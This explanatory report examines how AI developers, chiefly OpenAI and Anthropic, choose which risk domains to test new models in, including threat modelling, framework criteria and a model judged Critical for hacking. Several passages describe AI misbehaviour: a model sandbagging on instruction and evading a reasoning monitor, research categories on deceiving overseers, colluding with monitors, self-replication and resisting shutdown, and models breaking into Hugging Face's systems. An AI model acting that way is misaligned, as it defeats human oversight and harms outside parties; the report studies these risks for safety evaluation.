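# How AI Developers Choose Which Domains to Test a New Model In

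## What is tested before release, and how a domain gets on the list

Companies that build large AI models test each new one before they release it. They cannot test everything, so they have to choose which domains to test. A domain is a field of ability or behaviour that a developer can test as a unit, such as virology, hacking, persuasion or flattery of users. The models discussed here are general-purpose language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. They answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

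Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can write a lie that a careful reader would believe. A developer can learn a lot about a model's skill at lying this way and still know very little about how often it lies. Behaviour evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it is free to act in several ways, such as whether it lies to a customer when the truth would lose a sale.

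### Between training and release

Training has no sharp end. A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text, then on example answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Testing starts while this is still going on. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, the company describes testing "snapshots" from several points in training. Some of them were "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards and so refuse far less. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and their results.)

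*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a flawed update to ChatGPT, describes how the company tested models before release. Staff ran the candidate model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced employees also spent time talking to it, which the company called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user and with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health, and a bad result on these could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confident invention of facts), but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. For its most advanced models it added checks on cyberattacks and bioweapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company searched for harmful or unexpected behaviour.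 A candidate that passed these stages went to a small number of users in an A/B test, where the company compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Big launches came with a system card. OpenAI announced changes to the process in the same post, so this account applies to spring 2025.

Some of these stages are better than others at finding things nobody was looking for. A fixed set of questions limits what can be found, while red teamers and employees talking freely with the model can discover something unexpected. A trial with users might do so too, but only if the effect shows up in a metric the company records.

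Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in outside testers for particular questions. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how far the model could speed up AI research. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outsiders are especially useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack data or expertise. It is less clear whether they widen the choice of domains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer had often picked the assessor, paid for the work and defined its scope. An assessor working on those terms tests the domains the developer has chosen.

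Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, hacking, how the model handles harmful requests, its safety when acting on a computer, alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), its welfare, and ordinary capabilities from coding to healthcare.

### Why a developer has to choose

A general model can attempt almost any task that a person can put into words, and no finite set of tests covers them all. The same problem arises within a single domain. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) calls a complete set of tests for finding security flaws in software "essentially impractical", because even one class of flaws contains so many meaningfully different ones.

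Time is short as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts current practice into three kinds of assessment, with very different costs:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. It uses mostly automated benchmarks and takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for particular skills whose absence, experts believe, now holds attackers back. For a model near a worrying level this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something turns up.
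- A threat simulation has people work through a large part of an attack in a safe form, some with the model and some without, and measures how much the model helps. These studies cost so much that the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model, and suggests running them periodically instead.

The timings date from April 2025, and automation may have shortened some of them since. Automation saves less time in trials where human novices have to learn laboratory work. Anthropic therefore reserves the right to skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the results would probably not change its assessment.

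Testing more domains also leaves fewer resources for each. Gekker and colleagues argue that a team with a fixed budget must trade the quality of its tests against their number, and that neither one excellent test nor many poor ones are usually enough to support a conclusion. To add a domain properly, a developer therefore has to take staff and computing from domains already on the list or postpone the release.

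### From a feared harm to a test

The standard way to choose domains is to start from a harm and work backwards. A threat model describes who or what could cause the harm with a model, by which steps, and how large the harm would be. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, was an early statement of this approach. It focused on extreme harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which very few tests at the time addressed. It proposed testing for nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and said the list was not exhaustive. By 2025 the Frontier Model Forum was describing threat modelling as the basis of its members' assessments.

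The procedure has five steps, and Anthropic's biology tests on Mythos 5.1 show each of them at work.

1. Name a harm and the people who would do it. In one of Anthropic's threat models, people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon with potentially catastrophic results.
2. Find the abilities the harm requires, above all those the attackers lack. For a biological weapon these include planning how to acquire a pathogen, practical knowledge of virology, and getting DNA past the screening that synthesis companies carry out.
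3. Build proxy tasks, since nobody can let a model help make a real weapon. Anthropic used two long planning tasks, a set of virology questions with images, and a DNA design task.
4. Elicit the model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. The model's refusals lowered its scores on this kind of task, so Anthropic took several of the results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.
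5. Compare the result with a threshold. On the planning tasks Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the virology questions it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. On the DNA task it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, far short of the level at which Anthropic would register even low concern.

Scores like these do not by themselves determine whether a model has reached the threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic concluded, with stated uncertainty, that the model may have reached it, and released the model with the corresponding safeguards. It also doubts that the DNA task meaningfully measures the ability to produce designs that would work in a laboratory.

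The procedure is valuable because it gives a score meaning. A score on a virology quiz matters because someone has argued that a lack of virology knowledge keeps amateurs from making a weapon. But the procedure also narrows the testing, and each exclusion, however sensible, rests on an assumption about the world that could be wrong. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical official who worries about attacks on critical infrastructure, but only in the coming year and in one territory. If the territory has no nuclear plants, the official drops nuclear scenarios. The official is also concerned only with insiders, and so drops skill at scouting a network from outside. That leaves the ability to move between machines inside a network and do damage, with a threshold of success in 10% of attempts.

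A more serious problem is that the procedure begins with a harm somebody has already named. The Frontier Model Forum explains in some detail how experts build scenarios "once broad risk domains have been identified", but says much less about how developers identify those domains. In its later report on hacking, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers likewise start with a harm, map the paths to it, and build targeted tests from the map. Gekker and colleagues concede that listing every threat model in advance is "often unfeasible" and recommend revising the list as work proceeds. Published catalogues of AI risks help, though Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that they can give a misleading sense of completeness.

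*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The study graded only written policies, and a company may search more widely than its policy requires, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so.

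### Habit, law and the example of others

Developers choose only some of the domains they test from threat models. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability and Anthropic's short list of priority threats formalize this approach. At least three other influences also shape any real list.

Habit is probably the most common reason a domain gets on the list. A team that has to test a model in a few weeks starts with the tests it ran last time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, introduces its test areas in almost the same words as the September card and puts the same area first. Anthropic described all three of September's automated tests for known biological weapons as "previously developed". Reusing tests is useful because a developer can only say that a new model is more dangerous than the last one if it ran the same test on both. But a test can also stay in use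 after the developer has begun to doubt it. Anthropic had already voiced doubts about the DNA test in earlier cards, but it still reported the result in September "for completeness" and plans to drop the test in future.

Legal requirements can put a domain on the list even if the developer would not have chosen it. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of the most capable general models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to submit a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Because the California law holds a company to its own framework, a cautious legal department could be reluctant to list many domains. Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework to meet both sets of rules.

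Developers also react to each other: when one company reports an unexpected ability, others check their own models for it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to tell each other promptly about unexpected alignment problems. They were warier of sharing capability results, because doing so might lead a rival to hurry its own release. Companies' lists of test domains are similar, but this could be because the companies copied each other, followed the same law or reasoned alike.

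### Four ways to miss a domain

A blind spot is a domain in which a model has an important ability or behaviour that pre-release testing was not designed to find. Blind spots arise in at least four ways, and the invented examples below show why no single remedy works for all of them.

Sometimes a domain goes untested because nobody thought of it. For example, a model may be able to work out where an anonymous blogger lives from remarks about weather and late buses, a skill no one at the company had imagined. Better threat modelling might have helped, but only if someone had thought of the skill.

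Sometimes the developer considered the domain but ranked it too low. For example, a team might discuss whether its model could forge land deeds, judge the likely damage to be small and local, and spend the month testing the model's hacking ability instead. A year later, the team might learn that forged deeds have clogged a country's property registry.

Sometimes everyone agrees a domain is important, but no test for it exists. For example, a team might worry that pupils who study with its model will lose the ability to work alone. That effect would take a school year to appear, and the team's tests each last only one conversation.

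Finally, a developer can receive a warning and still release the model. For example, two employees trying out a model might report that it keeps nudging people to borrow money. No formal test covers this behavior, the formal test results look fine, and the manager releases the model on schedule. More tests would have strengthened the employees' case, but so would a rule allowing reports like theirs to delay a release.

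Weak elicitation is a different failure, in which the developer tests the right domain but does not get the model's best performance. Ziosi and colleagues list common causes: testers may allow the model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Skills can stay hidden this way for a long time. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. A model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

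Weak elicitation and a blind spot look the same from outside, because in both cases the public finds an ability that the developer did not report. A developer can fix weak elicitation by putting more effort into an existing test, but with a blind spot it has no test to improve. Weak elicitation can also lead to a blind spot. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who let a model skip the full set of dangerous-capability tests when they expect it to stay well below the frontier on general benchmarks. If a model scores low on those benchmarks only because of weak elicitation, the developer may never run the tests that would have shown what it can do.

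## OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria for deciding which domains to track. The framework is the company's policy on abilities that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version dates from December 2023, and OpenAI added the criteria in version 2, in April 2025.

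A domain that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category, and OpenAI measures it at every covered release, including every frontier model it plans to offer to outsiders and some systems that only its own staff use. OpenAI runs automated tests on each model, with warning scores set in advance. It can follow these with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red teaming by experts. A domain that could contribute to severe harm but misses a criterion may become a Research Category instead. OpenAI then commits to developing threat models and tests for it, but not to running the tests on every model.

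### Who decides

OpenAI begins with what it calls a holistic risk assessment. This draws on the company's own research and, "where appropriate", on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government and its partners. OpenAI also considers legal and policy requirements. It then maintains a threat model for each Tracked Category. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves these threat models.

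The advisory group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, but it can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decisions and can act without consulting the group. Outside experts can therefore argue for a domain but have no vote on it. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, and one of its committees can review them and demand reports.

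### The criteria at work

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it wrote the criteria. They apply to the risk that a capability creates:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm, with frontier AI enabling it.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: at least one plausible threat model in the domain ends in harm above the bar.
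- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. A larger scale, a less skilled attacker or a lower cost makes it a different outcome.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

The baseline is fixed at 2021, before ChatGPT. If OpenAI instead compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and none would ever count as new. But the criterion is easy to meet because an outcome can count as new for its scale, attacker or cost alone, so almost any crime that AI makes cheaper would pass.

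OpenAI's framework doesn't score each domain on each criterion, but the threat models give enough detail to work out a score. For cybersecurity, which is tracked, the causal path is easy to trace. A shortage of skilled people limits how many serious attacks anyone can mount, and a model that runs whole attacks by itself would remove that limit. Hacking is also unusually easy to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known software flaws. The model must turn each flaw into a working break-in and retrieve a secret code that the target machine generates for that attempt. A second AI system then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

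OpenAI's scenarios for severe harm include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls, and a major intrusion into international finance. OpenAI describes the cost of the financial intrusion as "multibillion-dollar", which could be well short of hundreds of billions, but only one scenario has to be severe enough. Expert teams could already find unknown flaws in 2021, so hacking counts as net new only because a model could do it more cheaply, more often or for less skilled people. Hacking meets the last criterion because a power cut does its damage immediately, even if engineers can repair the software after an attack.

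In 2023, OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons in one category. In version 2, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories. The company reasoned that some basic facts about weapon design are public, but building a working weapon requires extensive, classified knowledge. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment.

OpenAI does not track nuclear capabilities, largely because it cannot test for them properly, even though nuclear weapons have perhaps the most obvious capacity for mass death. Secrecy mainly makes the danger hard to measure, because a test needs an answer key and a private company cannot write a full one for a subject it is not allowed to study. Physical obstacles weaken the case that the danger is plausible, since a group with good advice would still need enriched uranium. Severity and immediacy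 are hardly in doubt. Whether the danger is net new depends on whether a model would let a smaller or poorer group do what only states have done, and judging that also takes classified knowledge.

I find this reasoning stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, which spread radioactive material and need no nuclear explosion.

OpenAI's points about fissile material don't apply to a device of that kind. The company groups the two kinds of risk together and gives nuclear risks priority because they are likely to be far more severe. It still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about these weapons and tests whether its models refuse to answer them. Those tests are behaviour evaluations, so they don't measure how much a model could help someone who got past the refusal.

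### Three Tracked Categories and five Research Categories

The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on itself. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

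OpenAI does not necessarily test every part of a category it tracks. It considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole category. The Astra card lists tests on virology, laboratory protocols and protein design, but none on making a chemical weapon. These tests could miss dangerous chemical capabilities in a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology.

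The Research Categories are:

- Long-range Autonomy: carrying out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, with no human directing it.
- Sandbagging: performing differently in safety or capability tests than in real use, so that the results mislead.
- Autonomous Replication and Adaptation: surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources, to the point of causing severe harm.
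- Undermining Safeguards: deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it, or sabotaging the code meant to contain it.
- Nuclear and Radiological: helping someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected.

AI self-improvement, Long-range Autonomy, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation were once a single domain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked "model autonomy", and a model could reach the Critical level in this domain by surviving and replicating in the wild, by stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or by doing AI research unaided. OpenAI later separated these abilities because they need different evaluations and pose different risks. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list and made the other two research categories because their threat models were not yet mature enough.

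OpenAI's case for tracking self-improvement shows that applying the criteria still takes a lot of judgement. The company calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, but describes the acceleration of AI research as "hard-to-track" and its harmful consequences as "hard-to-predict". The *measurable* criterion requires test scores to closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI can test whether a model debugs research code well, but it is much less clear that the score would meet that requirement.

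### What the criteria leave out

Requiring that a capability be measurable can keep a real danger off the list because nobody has built a test for it. The criterion is sensible because OpenAI must add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, and without a test it could not tell when that had happened. But the criterion also weakens OpenAI's incentive to build tests, since the company decides how much to spend on them and does not have to measure each release in a domain that lacks a good one.

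The severity bar also excludes harms that are small for each person but very widespread. Suppose a model gives slightly bad financial advice that costs 500 million people $100 each per year. The annual loss is $50 billion, which is below the bar. The four-year loss is $200 billion, which might qualify, but the harm would still fail the requirement that it be instantaneous or irremediable, because it built up slowly and better advice could have stopped it. OpenAI defends the high bar as a way to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. It moved persuasion to that other work on the same grounds, so the framework's thresholds do not govern it.

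OpenAI addresses the measurement problem with its Research Categories, which are meant partly to develop domains until OpenAI can track them. By September 2026, no Research Category had become a Tracked Category. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under version 2, covers the same three Tracked Categories that OpenAI assessed for GPT-6 Astra about 17 months later.

Promotion to a Tracked Category is not a fair measure for all five Research Categories, though. Sandbagging does not hurt anyone directly but makes tests for other dangers unreliable, and OpenAI says it includes some Research Categories for this reason. Promotion is a better measure for Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, since OpenAI's proposed response in 2025 was to make it a Tracked Category.

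Some of the research has produced tests. For the Astra card, OpenAI told the model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of those from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These experiments measure how well the model can sandbag when told to, and they don't show that it does so by choice. Still, OpenAI would have had to compare a result this bad with a threshold if it had come from a tracked domain, and there is no threshold for sandbagging.

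*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* criticized OpenAI for apparently not running autonomy evaluations, even though its plans depended on them. Those plans do depend on such evaluations, because one argument the framework allows for a model's safety is that the model cannot act autonomously for long enough to cause severe harm.

### The search for unknown unknowns

All five criteria apply to a domain that somebody has already proposed. In 2023 OpenAI also planned to look for domains that nobody had proposed. It wrote that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the framework's five key elements. The Preparedness team, which ran the dangerous-capability tests, was responsible for watching for new kinds of risk and arguing for adding them. It was to send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board.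 Aleksander Madry, who led the team, explained in a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, that this search was needed because careful evaluation of the things that are natural to check can still miss something important.

This was awkward to put into practice. The sample scorecard in the 2023 framework had a row for "Unknown Unknowns", with the risk marked "Low". OpenAI labeled the entries as illustrative, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could support a "Low" rating in that row.

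OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a public competition in which the company offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best accounts of unusual but plausible risks. It received hundreds of entries. The winners' ideas included interfering with patients' medical doses, provoking a financial crisis in a strategically important country, and crashing planes by disrupting radio communications. About 70% of entrants, however, stressed persuasion, which OpenAI already tracked, so the competition mostly confirmed an existing concern.

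Version 2 drops the phrase "unknown unknowns" and the team's duty to look for them. None of the change log's twelve entries mentions the removal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers at the time not to rely on the log because it was incomplete. OpenAI still promises to review the Tracked Categories periodically or when significant new information arrives, and to review the whole framework at least once a year. It may well still search for unfamiliar risks, since the assessment draws on "internal research and signals", but the written policy no longer assigns anyone to do so.

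It is also unclear whether OpenAI's preparedness team still exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

The best evidence for OpenAI's method comes from August 7, 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI had released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity only in February.

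A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The 2023 version of the first condition required exploits "across all software projects", which no finite set of tests could have confirmed. Version 2 changed this to "many" critical systems, so tests could show that a model had met the condition.

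In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and exploited a different one. So OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two zero-days.

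OpenAI's experts then set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas or expert knowledge. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took under 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

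That verdict took some judgement, because the detailed expert tests covered one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to many systems. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the stricter one.

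The episode is good evidence for tracking a domain closely. OpenAI had current tests, a threshold it had written down more than a year earlier, and a duty to act, and it raised the alarm before release. The episode is weaker evidence for using the five criteria to choose domains, because OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity in 2023, before the criteria existed, and hacking was on the list that Shevlane and colleagues proposed that year. A harder test would be whether the criteria pick out a domain that other developers had overlooked.

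The hacking tests also came close to measuring Long-range Autonomy, which OpenAI does not track. A model that works towards a break-in for 29 hours with no human direction meets much of the company's definition of that capability.

### What OpenAI did next

Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had not specified them, as a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

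The company slowed some of the work and, on August 7, paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can call in staff to interrupt it. The company also said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

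OpenAI had already paused some training for a different reason. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August 18, reports that its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment.

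On August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, OpenAI restarted the large run under its new requirements. The restart complied with the instruction to halt only if the new controls met a Critical standard. Version 2 does not define that standard, so OpenAI had to judge its own compliance. Its advisory group reviewed the safeguards, and its leadership found them sufficient.

Version 2 was still in force at that point. In May, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal requirements, it had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In September, it judged Astra by the April 2025 thresholds. It released the model on September 3 but at first limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

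## Anthropic's short list of priority threats

Anthropic also saves its deepest assessments for a few dangers. Whereas OpenAI requires a domain to meet all five of its criteria, Anthropic weighs several considerations without a fixed threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this approach as part of a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which the company first published in 2023 and rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risks" to mean the worst harms advanced AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

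Since the rewrite, Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers the company's models together, including some that only its staff use. In it, the company weighs the models' abilities against their safeguards. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Each report must include the company's criteria for choosing which threats to assess.

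### How Anthropic picks its threats

Anthropic set out four criteria in an appendix to its first *Risk Report* (2026), from February:

- *Likely and large damage*: the threat combines a high potential for damage with a high likelihood that the damage will happen.
- *A clear role for AI*: AI adds risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions already create.
- *A check against history*: attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past get lower priority, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
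- *Additional factors*: these include whether work on one threat prepares the company for others, and how hard it is to get early warning and respond in time.

Anthropic treats a lack of early warning signs as a reason to concentrate on prevention, since waiting for a bad test result would then be a poor plan. Early warning plays nearly the opposite role in OpenAI's *measurable* criterion.

The check against history helps keep vivid scenarios that attackers have hardly ever tried off the list. The exception for cases where AI might change historical patterns is very wide, though, because that possibility is the main reason to worry about AI.

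Anthropic keeps the list short because it thinks close work on a few risks should produce sturdier safeguards and analyses, which often partly carry over to other risks. It argues that the alternative is "spreading ourselves thin trying to analyze a much larger number". Other teams at the company work on risks left off the list (child safety, political bias, self-harm, flattery of users and the effects of AI on jobs), but the Risk Reports do not rate them.

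### The four threats

The February report rated four threats:

- *Non-novel chemical or biological weapons*: individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain a known kind of weapon. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible".
- *Novel chemical or biological weapons*: better-resourced groups, perhaps with expert backing, make a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rated this risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty".
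- *High-stakes sabotage*: a model with wide access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic again chose "very low but not negligible".
- *Automated research and development in key domains*: models speed up technical progress so much that they upset the balance of power within or between countries, or pursue dangerous goals of their own with the new technology. Anthropic rated this "very low".

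Novel weapons are on the list even though no past attack resembles the scenario, so the check against history is not a veto.

The argument for including sabotage was less direct, because most of its harm comes through other catastrophes. Anthropic gave priority to cases in which sabotage would raise the likelihood of such a catastrophe by at least 50%. At that threshold, sabotage adds about half as much expected harm as the other catastrophes already carry. Anthropic also expected work on sabotage to give it early practice with problems it will meet in its other priorities. Because sabotage depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, the company relies partly on behaviour evaluations, including automated audits in which one model probes another.

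Anthropic kept all four threats in the July version of its policy but redefined some of them. It had revised the threshold for novel weapons in May, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). A model now reaches that threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do without a type of specialist that numbers perhaps a few hundred worldwide. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Sabotage became "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The August report puts the two weapons threats under one heading, so *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to it, counts three threats instead of four.

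In 2025 Anthropic's thresholds had covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well. The current four mention only chemical and biological ones.

### AI research stands in for every other field

Anthropic's policy gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples of fields where very fast progress from automated research could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic focuses its evaluations on AI research alone, for three reasons. AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields, and speeding it up could by itself bring on all the other threats sooner.

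The third reason is the strongest because it would justify starting with AI research even if every field were equally easy to test. The second raises the same problem as OpenAI's list. Measurability helps decide which part of a threat Anthropic tests, although it is not among the company's criteria for choosing a threat.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

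Doubling the pace is hard, as an example from Anthropic shows. In a normal year, the developer in the example uses three times as much computing power and uses it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so to double its pace, the developer would have to achieve an 81-fold scaleup in one year. Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

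Even this relatively tractable field has become hard to measure. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". One newer test, CoBench, could still measure improvement. According to Mowshowitz, it asks a model to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, handles reliably. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%.

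CoBench tests for replacement, but the pace of research could double long before that, and acceleration turned out to be the part that mattered.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check those conclusions. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

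Five days later Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the company relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

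The difference could affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report. The July policy requires one if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. But a company can meet the threshold through its rate of progress without declaring any particular model highly capable, so on a literal reading, the November announcement does not necessarily trigger the review.

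Anthropic was right to measure AI research, since that is where it met the threshold. But the announcement gives no information about robotics or weapons development. The company looked at other fields for the August report, though much less closely. By Mowshowitz's account, the robotics estimate came from one interviewee, who thought AI had sped up research by 10%. In biotechnology, physical bottlenecks still kept the effect small. Anthropic also checked energy, semiconductors, weapons development, neurotechnology and nanotechnology, and mostly found it was too early to see much.

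Mowshowitz is not very worried by this, because he expects acceleration in most other fields to lag behind acceleration in AI. If he is right, a test of AI research also gives early warning of acceleration in those fields. The assumption is weakest where progress depends mainly on software. For example, a model unusually good at coordinating swarms of drones could shift a military balance without making AI research any faster, and neither CoBench nor a measure of overall AI progress would detect that.

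### Hacking is off the list but still gets tested

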